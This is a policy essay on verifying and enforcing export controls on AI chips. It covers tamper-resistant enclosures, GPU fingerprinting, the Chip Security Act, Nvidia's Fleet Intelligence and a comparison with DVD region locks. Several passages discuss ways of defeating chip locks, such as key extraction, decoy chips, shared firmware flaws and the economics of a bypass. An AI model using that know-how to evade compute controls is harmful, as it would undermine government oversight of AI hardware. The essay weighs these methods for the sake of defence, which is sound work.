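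Much about these protections is not public. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave out details of the encryption methods and security certifications, and do not quantify how hard it would be to read the fused key. Tee and Happel had to develop their method of recognising GPUs largely by trial and error, because the chips' inner workings are proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the documentation how long the firmware check will last. Earlier locks that checked signatures lasted from 11 days to more than 12 years.

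### Why physical possession still matters

Nvidia's confidential mode protects against basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connections between a GPU and the rest of the server to read the data, but not against sophisticated ones. That level of protection is reasonable for a cloud company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. But an exported chip may spend years in a building controlled by the person it is supposed to restrict.

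Researchers have publicly demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware, and Tee and Happel treat extracting a GPU's keys as possible. A decoy with a copied key could answer location checks while the real chip worked somewhere else, perhaps with Nvidia's firmware unchanged. But the copied key would identify only that one chip and could not sign firmware for others, so the attacker would have to repeat the extraction on every chip.

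*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defence of this technology, attributes the successful attacks to a lack of demand for better protection. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas in which confidential computing takes place.) Intel, for instance, included stronger memory protection in one product and later removed it because it slowed the processor. If the argument is right, chip makers could do considerably better. But it also suggests that they will drop protections customers do not value, much as drive makers did the minimum for region codes.

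*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* is more sceptical about cloud hardware that companies sell as protection against its own operator. It argues that the technology works best when the person relying on the device also holds it. Export controls reverse this arrangement, because the government has to rely on a device held by the party it suspects.

### Enclosures that react to tampering

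One response is to seal the chip inside an enclosure that detects intrusion, like the one proposed for the guarantee processor. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase the device's keys. The device could then no longer prove its identity, so a remote verifier would know something was wrong without a visit. But a false alarm could be expensive if it permanently disabled the chip.

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wanted their enclosure to withstand tampering by governments, but said this needed more research. Ansari cites a later estimate by the same group that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

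*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions two start-ups, TamperSec and Earendil, that are building tamper protection for servers instead of chips. This protection would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

### Many checks instead of one

An attacker usually has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of separate licence checks on each chip would shift the advantage to the defender, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them. The main version of the proposal also stores only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret to extract.

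Many identical checks could still share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptographic methods and some that use no cryptography.

In one design without cryptography, the check and the licensing authority share 10,000 secret bits. Each licence must contain the correct values of 50 of them, which the check chooses at random. Petrie expects a chip to need about 100 of these licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. Someone trying to forge the next licence would then know about 25 of its 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. If the check accepted only one guess per second, trying them all would take about 13 months. This design is weaker than ordinary cryptography, but it would still work if someone broke the cryptography in the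 other checks.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each check once designers add defences against physical attack. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such defences require extra space, power and design work. The space may not matter much. If each check needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 checks would still use only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors. The extra power and design work are harder to estimate.

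### Recognising a GPU by its physical differences

*DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes how a website could use tiny differences in the speed of a GPU's parts to tell otherwise identical devices apart and track their users. Tee and Happel use the same general idea to identify AI chips without relying on a key.

In the test, the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter repeatedly. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so the record of these races serves as a fingerprint. The server sends a starting number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. Because a new seed produces a new fingerprint, the owner cannot save an old answer and send it again.

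The manufacturer or a regulator would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip went on sale. Later, a server would send the chip an unused seed, compare its reply with the record and time the reply.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs to make the recorded fingerprint and the other two to test it. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the differences between corresponding entries. For example, the short fingerprints (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 4) differ by 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. They matched each test run to the recorded fingerprint with the smallest total difference.

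A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised that to 100 percent.

With so few GPUs, the 100 percent result doesn't rule out errors. Its 95 percent confidence interval starts at 98.5 percent, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, the server would make 15,000 mistakes each time it checked a million chips. Accuracy might also fall as the number of chips grew, because more of them would resemble one another. Tee and Happel expect that a larger system would need more fingerprints from each chip.

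They also have not established whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, travels, restarts or changes temperature. If it changes, an honest owner could fail the check.

The method's speed is another problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a server next to a chip in Seoul would need a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. If the running time varied by 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that such variation could hide a chip's move, and that an owner might also hide one by making the calculation run faster. For now, fingerprints are therefore more promising for identifying a chip than as part of a precise location check.

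The whole method also fails if someone can calculate the right fingerprint without the chip. Tee and Happel think that proving this impossible for any one test would be difficult. They suggest developing many different tests and keeping some unused, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next. (Happel works for TamperSec, so he has a commercial interest in better protection for hardware.)

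### Companies, private groups and states

How much protection is enough depends on who owns the chips. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary.

| Owner | Likely methods | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Mostly changes to software or firmware | Make evasion more expensive than compliance |
| Well-resourced non-state group | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make evasion more expensive than compliance |
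| State with specialised laboratories | Physical attacks on individual chips, or interference in manufacturing | Leave evidence that others can detect |

DVD drive owners had fewer resources than any of these groups, but they used the kind of method Ansari expects companies to use. The firmware checks on current GPUs can in principle block that method, so the history of the DVD is least useful for predicting what would happen if a company tried to install altered firmware on its GPUs.

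The DVD precedent is more useful for assessing the threat from private groups, if only as a warning that others can easily copy a workaround. Such a group might pay for one difficult physical attack, and the damage would depend on whether it could reuse the result on thousands of other chips.

States could carry out such attacks more reliably, though probably not on thousands of chips. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state inserting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. To detect this, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

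### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari's standard for states, which is evidence of tampering, comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them using visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It does this with the consent of the states it inspects.

A similar system for chips would need to examine only a sample of the enclosures. Suppose a country had 100,000 chips and had tampered with 1 percent of them. If inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided that the damage was visible.

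This calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips and can visit any of them. They can't visit a smuggled chip in an unknown building, so they won't see its broken seal. If the enclosure erased its keys, the chip would stop responding to remote checks, but officials might already have known that it was missing. They could refuse to sell more chips to the original buyer, but that wouldn't recover the smuggled ones.

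The standard suits a treaty better, because its members would have agreed to inspections and would want to avoid being caught. However, Brundage and colleagues, whose auditing framework Ansari cites, consider its highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware. Inspections would also have to be frequent. If a state could finish training a forbidden model between two visits, inspectors might find the evidence too late to prevent the harm.

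### What hardware adds over software

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, has questioned what hardware mechanisms add to software ones. His caution is most persuasive where the company running the chips is willing to cooperate, since software can then monitor their use without new chips. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues rated monitoring based on such records "highly feasible", and that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model.

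But nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work. A cloud company's records also do not cover chips that other companies run in their own buildings. Hardware adds more when the owner controls the software and has a reason to lie. Nvidia's restriction on communication between consumer GPUs, for instance, failed because only a driver enforced it.

Later work answers part of Heim's question. CNAS (2024) points out that Google already uses a hardware-based system to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. This shows that the technique works on a large scale, but Google is checking its own chips and has no reason to falsify the results. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, makes a stronger case for hardware. A developer could use hardware-based verification to prove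 to outsiders that a model had passed certain safety tests, without revealing sensitive information. Outsiders would have much less reason to believe a result from software that the developer could freely alter.

Such proofs are mostly not yet available. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues thought nobody could yet verify a customer's work in detail without seeing the code or data, although confidential computing was getting closer. O'Gara and colleagues hope reliable hardware could eventually spare more countries from export controls. But they accept that governments might need extremely high confidence in it before lifting existing controls, and would probably still want other safeguards.

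## What have governments and Nvidia put in place so far?

The United States and Nvidia have concentrated on locating exported AI chips. They are responding to diversion, which means moving chips to a place or user that export rules forbid. American officials worry most about chips that end up in China.

### Evidence of diversion to China

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had never before acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it embarrasses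 Nvidia. Huang maintained that the company had followed the export rules.

Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and Nvidia is now investigating whether the company or its affiliates smuggled any of the chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling so far. The Justice Department is also investigating.

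In March 2026 the department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its co-founders, in a smuggling case worth billions of dollars. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that two senators then asked the commerce secretary to look into Huang's earlier statements, which they suspected had helped Nvidia get licences for sales to China.

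Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. If the estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 is right, the chips would be worth about $11 billion at $25,000 each and would fill four training clusters of 100,000 chips. A 2025 CNAS estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Prosecutions cover only the cases that investigators find, and successful smugglers leave few records. This makes any countermeasure hard to judge, because nobody can say what share of the smuggled chips it catches.

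Chinese companies can also use American chips that stay outside China. At the hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this use, because the chips are where they should be. The Commerce Department has responded with separate rules on remote access, which matter most for businesses in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

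### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, drafted a detailed version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Congress may still change the wording.

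The draft covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers containing them, if they already fall under certain export control categories. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. The rules would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not to chips in the United States. The forbidden destinations are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the commerce secretary adds.

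Exporters could satisfy the Act in several ways, depending on what the department accepts:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically visits the approved site and counts the chips.
- **Company assurances.** An American company, its subsidiary or another business that the secretary considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for every chip. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
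- **Signal timing.** A trusted server measures how long a chip takes to answer, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods.** The secretary may accept anything that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The second option would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. It would help little with a chip sold through a chain of resellers, because no American company would still control the chip.

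The department could vary the method by region and by company, so it could accept audits alone for some exports. Those chips would need no new function. The Act also does not order the department to require location checks that need new hardware.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits do not have to be unannounced. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the count or remove anything incriminating, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection does not depend on legal subtleties. The department could address it by requiring unannounced audits in its rules.

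The draft sets these deadlines:

| Time after the Act becomes law | Commerce Department's task |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start studying possible methods and their costs |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which methods it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Publish final rules and require a method for exported chips |
| 2 years | Report on stronger methods, then report again each year for three years |
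| Up to 2 years after completing that study | Require stronger methods, if it chooses |

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. Stronger methods might not become compulsory until about the end of 2030. These are the latest permitted dates, and the department could move faster.

The first rules may use only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The draft leaves the harder problems, including how to stop owners from tampering with chips or disabling the checks, to the later studies. These studies must also consider whether a method would slow the chip or introduce new security flaws, and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat the method "at-scale". That estimate would help show whether the cost of evasion rises with the number of chips, as Burga wants.

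Remote use gets less attention than smuggling. In its first study, the department must look for ways to detect both illegal access to chips and illegal diversion, but the requirement on exporters covers only diversion.

The draft would also let the secretary waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

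### The bill's progress through Congress

Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, including the Democrat Bill Foster. The eight sponsors were divided evenly between the two parties (Huizenga, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined a security mechanism very broadly, covering any that used software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and gave no examples. The sponsors hoped that better detection would let the United States relax some export controls and send larger shipments to friendly countries.

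A July 2025 redraft, available from the U.S. House of Representatives, named audits and company certifications as acceptable methods. This made the bill easier to comply with, since companies could now be sure they had options besides a location signal. Huizenga also offered the Act that year as an amendment to a larger House bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By then the main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year. Rehman suspects that the chip industry pressed for the delay, but offers no direct evidence. The earlier version also obliged the secretary to require stronger methods if the secretary considered them appropriate, but the revision only permits this.

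Huizenga's June 2026 draft is weaker than the committee's version in two other ways. The committee wanted the final rules to include a duty to tell BIS, the export control agency, when a check failed or someone tampered with a chip. Under the June draft, the rules "may include" that duty. The committee also wanted exporters to verify their chips "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June draft ties the requirement to whatever the secretary recommends after the first study. The first change could matter a great deal, because a company that doesn't have to report a failed check might keep the result to itself.

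In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the bill would increase government spending by about $12 million over the first few years. It also expected the cost to private companies to stay below the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive.

Congressional leaders then decided to put the Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other export control measures. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling chips as powerful as its Blackwell models to China for at least 18 months. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators had to combine the two bills.

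Scott gave his support on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and predicts the combined text within days. On 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was therefore still a bill. Its chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can still remove or rewrite a section before the final votes.

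### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia has begun to require its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional service. A data centre operator installs a program that sends measurements from the servers to a website run by Nvidia. In December 2025 Nvidia said the software could monitor, among other things, power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, the condition of connections between chips, errors and software settings.

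The software checks locations by combining data from the servers with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia stressed in 2025 that its Fleet Intelligence service was read-only. It could collect information about a chip but could not change the chip's settings, so it could not slow the chip down or turn it off.

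Nvidia's monitoring has since become less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

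This policy seems meant for customers like Megaspeed. But the announcement gives no start date for the requirement and no penalty for a company that refuses the software or later removes it. Nvidia could presumably withhold new chips, but that would hurt a shell company much less than a cloud company that wants to keep growing, because a smuggler who already has the chips may never need to order again under the same name.

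The software covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement. That is enough to show the system works outside a laboratory, but a single large training cluster can contain as many chips. Nvidia's requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a manufacturer, university or government that runs its own chips would not have to install the software unless it also operated as one.

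Nvidia would also be checking on customers it profits from. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would avoid this conflict of interest. But Nvidia knows its chips and customers better than an outsider would, and after Huang's testimony it has a strong reason to show Congress that it can catch smugglers.

### Would location checks create a backdoor?

Nvidia has objected to built-in controls since the first months of the bill. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should have neither kill switches, which let someone disable a device remotely, nor backdoors, which are hidden ways into it. His main argument was that a backdoor built for one government would also attract hackers and hostile states. The owner could not remove a weakness that was in the hardware.

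Reber cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read encrypted communications, and researchers found flaws in its design. Reber also anticipated a comparison with phones, which owners can locate or erase remotely. He considered those features acceptable because they are optional software that the owner controls.

The bill's supporters reply that reporting a chip's location does not disable anything. Under the June draft, the Act does not require a kill switch, geofencing, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's security. FDD Action, a group that campaigns for the bill, endorses it in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) and presents the required measures as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

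This reply addresses the concern about a kill switch better than the one about a backdoor. Software that only signs a response to a timing signal would not need to accept commands, so it could be much less dangerous than the systems Reber described. But any program added to a server might contain a flaw, and the draft itself calls for the department to study whether stronger methods would introduce new flaws.

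Critics can also worry about what comes later. Under the clause, the Act does not order a kill switch, but it does not clearly forbid one either, and the department keeps its other enforcement powers. The later studies must also cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. Once chips regularly prove their location, a government could introduce region locking more easily, because the hardest part would already exist. That would still take a further decision, which lawmakers could oppose at that point.

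Nvidia's decision of 30 November has weakened its own side of the argument. Fleet Intelligence is still read-only software, so Nvidia can require it and oppose kill switches without contradicting itself. But Reber defended phone tracking on the grounds that the owner chooses it, and foreign neoclouds will now have little choice about using Fleet Intelligence.

### Can companies build reliable location checks?

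The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has also questioned whether location checks would work, calling the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia privately told him that the tracking in his bill was technically doable, according to an *MIT Technology Review* story summarised by Newsroom America.

Foster is a physicist who once designed chips, so he could probably follow the technical discussion. He also co-wrote the bill and has an interest in repeating the remark. His account is easier to believe now that Nvidia has its own location software on more than 100,000 GPUs.

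The two sides may mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia has shown that its software can estimate the locations of chips whose owners cooperate. It has not shown that the software would catch an owner who tampered with it, or that it could tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on. The bill's first rules require "reliable verification" only with techniques that are already feasible, so they do not demand either of these abilities. The department will have to decide how many errors it can accept.

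### China's reaction

Chinese officials raised the issue before any American rule existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export rules. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Reber published his blog post a few days later, so he was addressing customers in China as well as lawmakers in Washington.

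The regulator published no technical evidence at the time, and it may have had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, such as helping Chinese manufacturers. But even an unproven suspicion of a backdoor can lead a buyer to prefer another supplier. If enough foreign customers turned to Chinese chips, American location checks would cover a shrinking share of the world's AI hardware. The draft's yearly review of foreign competitors and its waiver address this risk.

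In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the plan to put the three export measures into the defence bill. It objected to the restrictions as a whole, which include a ban on sales, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Being more open about how location checks work might reassure some foreign buyers, but it would not address that objection.

### Which measures refuse a use?

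An RPC-2 drive would not play a disc from the wrong region. None of the main American measures would make an AI chip block work in the same way.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's visits to customers | In use | Reports where chips are |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use; Nvidia has announced that foreign neoclouds must install it | Reports where chips are and how they are running |
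| Audits and company assurances under the Chip Security Act | Bill before Congress | Report where chips are |
| Signal timing under the Chip Security Act | Bill before Congress | Gives evidence of where a chip is |
| Commerce Department's remote access rules | Issued; Nvidia is applying them worldwide | Restrict access through cloud companies |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bill before Congress | Bans some sales to China |

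The remote access rules and the sales ban restrict who can use or buy chips, but they rely on companies to turn customers away. A chip already smuggled into China would run normally under every measure in the table.

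## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between AI chips and DVD drives. The closest is an essay by the security researcher Rohlf (2024). He compares built-in controls on AI chips to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that studios and publishers use to restrict what customers do with films, music and software. He never mentions DVDs, but his argument also applies to CSS and region codes because they are forms of DRM.

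### The comparison with digital rights management

Rohlf has in mind a chip that checks a signed licence before it does certain work, then reports its use to whoever issued the licence. He calls this "conceptually very similar" to DRM in how it works and enforces its rules.

He concludes that such a system must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. A state would search the firmware for flaws and might try to steal the source code or break into the engineers' computers, so the maker could not rely on keeping the design secret. Fixing a flaw would be harder than usual because the adversary would have the chips.

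This standard is too strict for some purposes. Nvidia's mining limit was far from perfect, but it cost many miners money for about a year. Rohlf's other requirement, that the effort of an attack should rise with the number of chips, is more useful because a limit that meets it can have flaws and still keep most chips locked.

Rohlf also thinks there is "no protection at all" unless every chip covered by the export controls has the lock, since an adversary would use the others. Gomes (2026) disagrees in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that a rule can start with new chips, as the Montreal Protocol started with new production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The share of unlocked chips then falls as locked ones come into use. For example, if every new chip had the lock and the world's stock of chips doubled every year, unlocked chips would make up one-eighth of the stock after three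 years.

But the number of unlocked chips would fall only as they wore out. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that enough untracked chips could support a forbidden training run even if they were a small share of the total. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Rohlf's claim of "no protection at all" is therefore too strong, but the protection would weaken each year unless governments also kept track of the old chips.

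Vipra's comparison with DRM, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, is more about whether such controls are desirable. Vipra argues that DRM tied customers to particular suppliers, and that governments could extend controls on chips beyond their original purpose. Studios extended DVD controls in a similar way, by using a copy-protection licence to enforce regions as well.

Vipra expects little resistance from independent programmers, because chipmaking is secretive, extremely expensive and concentrated in a few companies. That is a good reason to doubt that hobbyists will build a rival chip, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will remove a limit from an existing one, because removing a limit doesn't require a factory.

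Supporters of built-in controls choose other precedents. Besides the iPhone, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) mentions the licences that unlock commercial software.

### Drives and chips point by point

| Point of comparison | RPC-2 DVD drive | Data-centre AI chip | Effect on a chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks | No public requirement for signatures | Signed firmware, with protection against old versions | Much stronger |
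| Value of one device | An ordinary computer part | About $25,000 to $30,000 | Stronger motive to bypass it |
| Owners | Mostly households | Mostly large companies, some of them backed by states | Fewer but richer opponents |
| Reuse of one bypass | Owners of the same model | Possibly every chip of the same model | Depends on the design |
| Need for the maker | Very little | Support and new chips; regular licences under some proposals | Stronger, except for smuggled chips |
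| Visibility to inspectors | None | Good for large, declared data centres | Stronger, except for hidden chips |
| Legal penalties | Mainly a risk for suppliers of unlocking tools | Large for exporters and smugglers | Stronger where courts can reach |
| Maker's interest in the lock | Barely any | Mixed | Slightly stronger |
| Ways to avoid the lock | Region-free players, copies, other software | Older chips, non-American chips, rented chips, more efficient models | Weaker, but less so than for DVDs |

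Signed firmware is the clearest difference between DVD players and AI chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists protection against older firmware and a way to revoke keys. Petrie argued that these features could let a company add offline licensing through a firmware update, perhaps within a year and even on chips it had already sold. Offline licensing would be simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would only have to count its clock cycles and stop at a set total, without recognising what kind of work it was doing.

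The maker's signed firmware could still contain a flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that, without a major effort, mechanisms on AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair. The same chip has to do the work and check it, so better security may require a new chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper suggests putting the checks in separate hardware built specifically for security.

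Replacing a drive's firmware could void the warranty, and Petrie suggests similar pressure on the owners of AI chips, who could lose their warranty or find it harder to get approval for future purchases if they refused the licensing update. This would probably work better than it did with drives, because a broken chip is expensive to replace and large companies keep buying new chips. It would not work on a smuggler, who probably has no warranty to lose.

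### One unlocked device or thousands

A single unlocked AI chip is of little use for training a leading model, but a few GPUs can run the finished model, according to Barnett. If a dangerous model leaked, a few unlocked chips would be enough to use it, just as one region-free player was enough for a family. Usage limits are therefore more promising for restricting training than for stopping people from running models.

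Large clusters are also easier to find. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and Ansari adds that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared one by its heat. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips inside are doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much a country has enriched its uranium, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish a forbidden calculation from a permitted one. They would need records from the chips themselves.

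AI chips could be more vulnerable than DVD drives in one respect, because a large cluster may contain thousands of chips of the same model. Rohlf gives the example of a programming flaw shared by every chip, which would let an attacker use one bypass on all of them.

A company or government would probably keep its bypass secret, whereas hobbyists published their DVD firmware. Secrecy would limit the number of unlocked chips. But it would also prevent the chip's maker from learning about the flaw and fixing it, whereas Apple was able to find out about flaws in the iPhone and fix them.

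### Penalties and the maker's interests

A person who changed a drive's firmware at home had little reason to fear enforcement, but breaking export rules is riskier. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* mentions a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems over its chip design technology. It also argues that penalties should be much higher and that BIS lacks the people, technology and funding to enforce its rules. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up.

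These penalties mainly deter people who sell and ship chips. Someone in China who already has the chips has much less to fear from an American court.

In 2024 CNAS recommended a bargain for AI chips much like the one behind the CSS licence. The US government would promise chip makers better access to export markets if they added specified security features. This could give Nvidia a commercial reason to build a lock, but Nvidia might then do only the minimum, as drive makers did. Petrie wants outside researchers to test any licensing system, because chip makers may care more about keeping it cheap and convenient than about making it secure. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips.

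Nvidia also has a reason not to build a lock, since it worries about losing the trust of overseas customers, as Transformer reports.

### Ways to avoid the lock

A region-free DVD player was an almost perfect substitute for a locked one, but the substitutes for a restricted AI chip are worse. Older chips are slower, and a cloud company can cut off a customer who rents its chips.

Still, developers can partly make up for poor hardware. Gomes quotes earlier research that found people denied chips turn to smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud services, and later to larger numbers of weaker chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can make their models more efficient. It accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that China's DeepSeek still released a strong model for much less than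 its American competitors.

Vipra argues that American controls encourage China to make its own advanced chips, which would carry no American lock. This is plausible, but a lock may not change China's plans much. Tang and Tran found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China did not appear to be changing the country's push for domestic technology. If China keeps developing its own chips even when it can buy American ones, it probably has reasons other than American controls.

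### When a bypass pays

A simple model shows how these differences interact. Let v be the value that an owner gains by unlocking one device. A bypass pays when:

v > F/n + m + pL

Here F is the one-off cost of finding the bypass, n is the number of devices it unlocks, and m is the cost of applying it to each device. p is the chance that the owner is caught, and L is the owner's loss per device if caught.

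The table applies this to a DVD drive and three versions of a 10,000-chip cluster. All the numbers are invented except the $25,000 price of a chip, which stands in for the value of unlocking one.

| | DVD drive | Cluster: one flaw unlocks all chips | Cluster: each chip needs separate work | Cluster: detection is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per device (v) | $20 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
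| One-off cost (F) | $20,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Devices unlocked (n) | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One-off cost per device (F/n) | $1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Further cost per device (m) | $5 | $100 | $20,000 | $100 |
| Chance of detection (p) | 0% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Loss if detected (L) | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss (pL) | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
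| Total cost per device | $6 | $7,100 | $27,000 | $29,100 |
| Does the bypass pay? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The drive's owner gains $20 at a cost of $6, which covers time, risk and a share of the programmer's work. In practice the cost was often lower, because hobbyists did the programming and gave away the result.

If one flaw unlocks the whole cluster, its owner gains $17,900 per chip, or $179 million in total. Making the flaw harder to find would raise F, but this would mainly stop small owners, because large owners can spread the cost over more chips. With these numbers, the bypass already doesn't pay for anyone with fewer than about 2,200 chips. But governments worry most about large clusters, and F would have to exceed $229 million before the bypass stopped paying for this one, or $2.29 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

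### Why defenders try to raise m and p

The cost of tampering with each chip does not fall as the cluster grows. In his 2024 paper, Petrie therefore prioritizes stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips, and his later design for embedded off-switches is meant to make every chip expensive to unlock.

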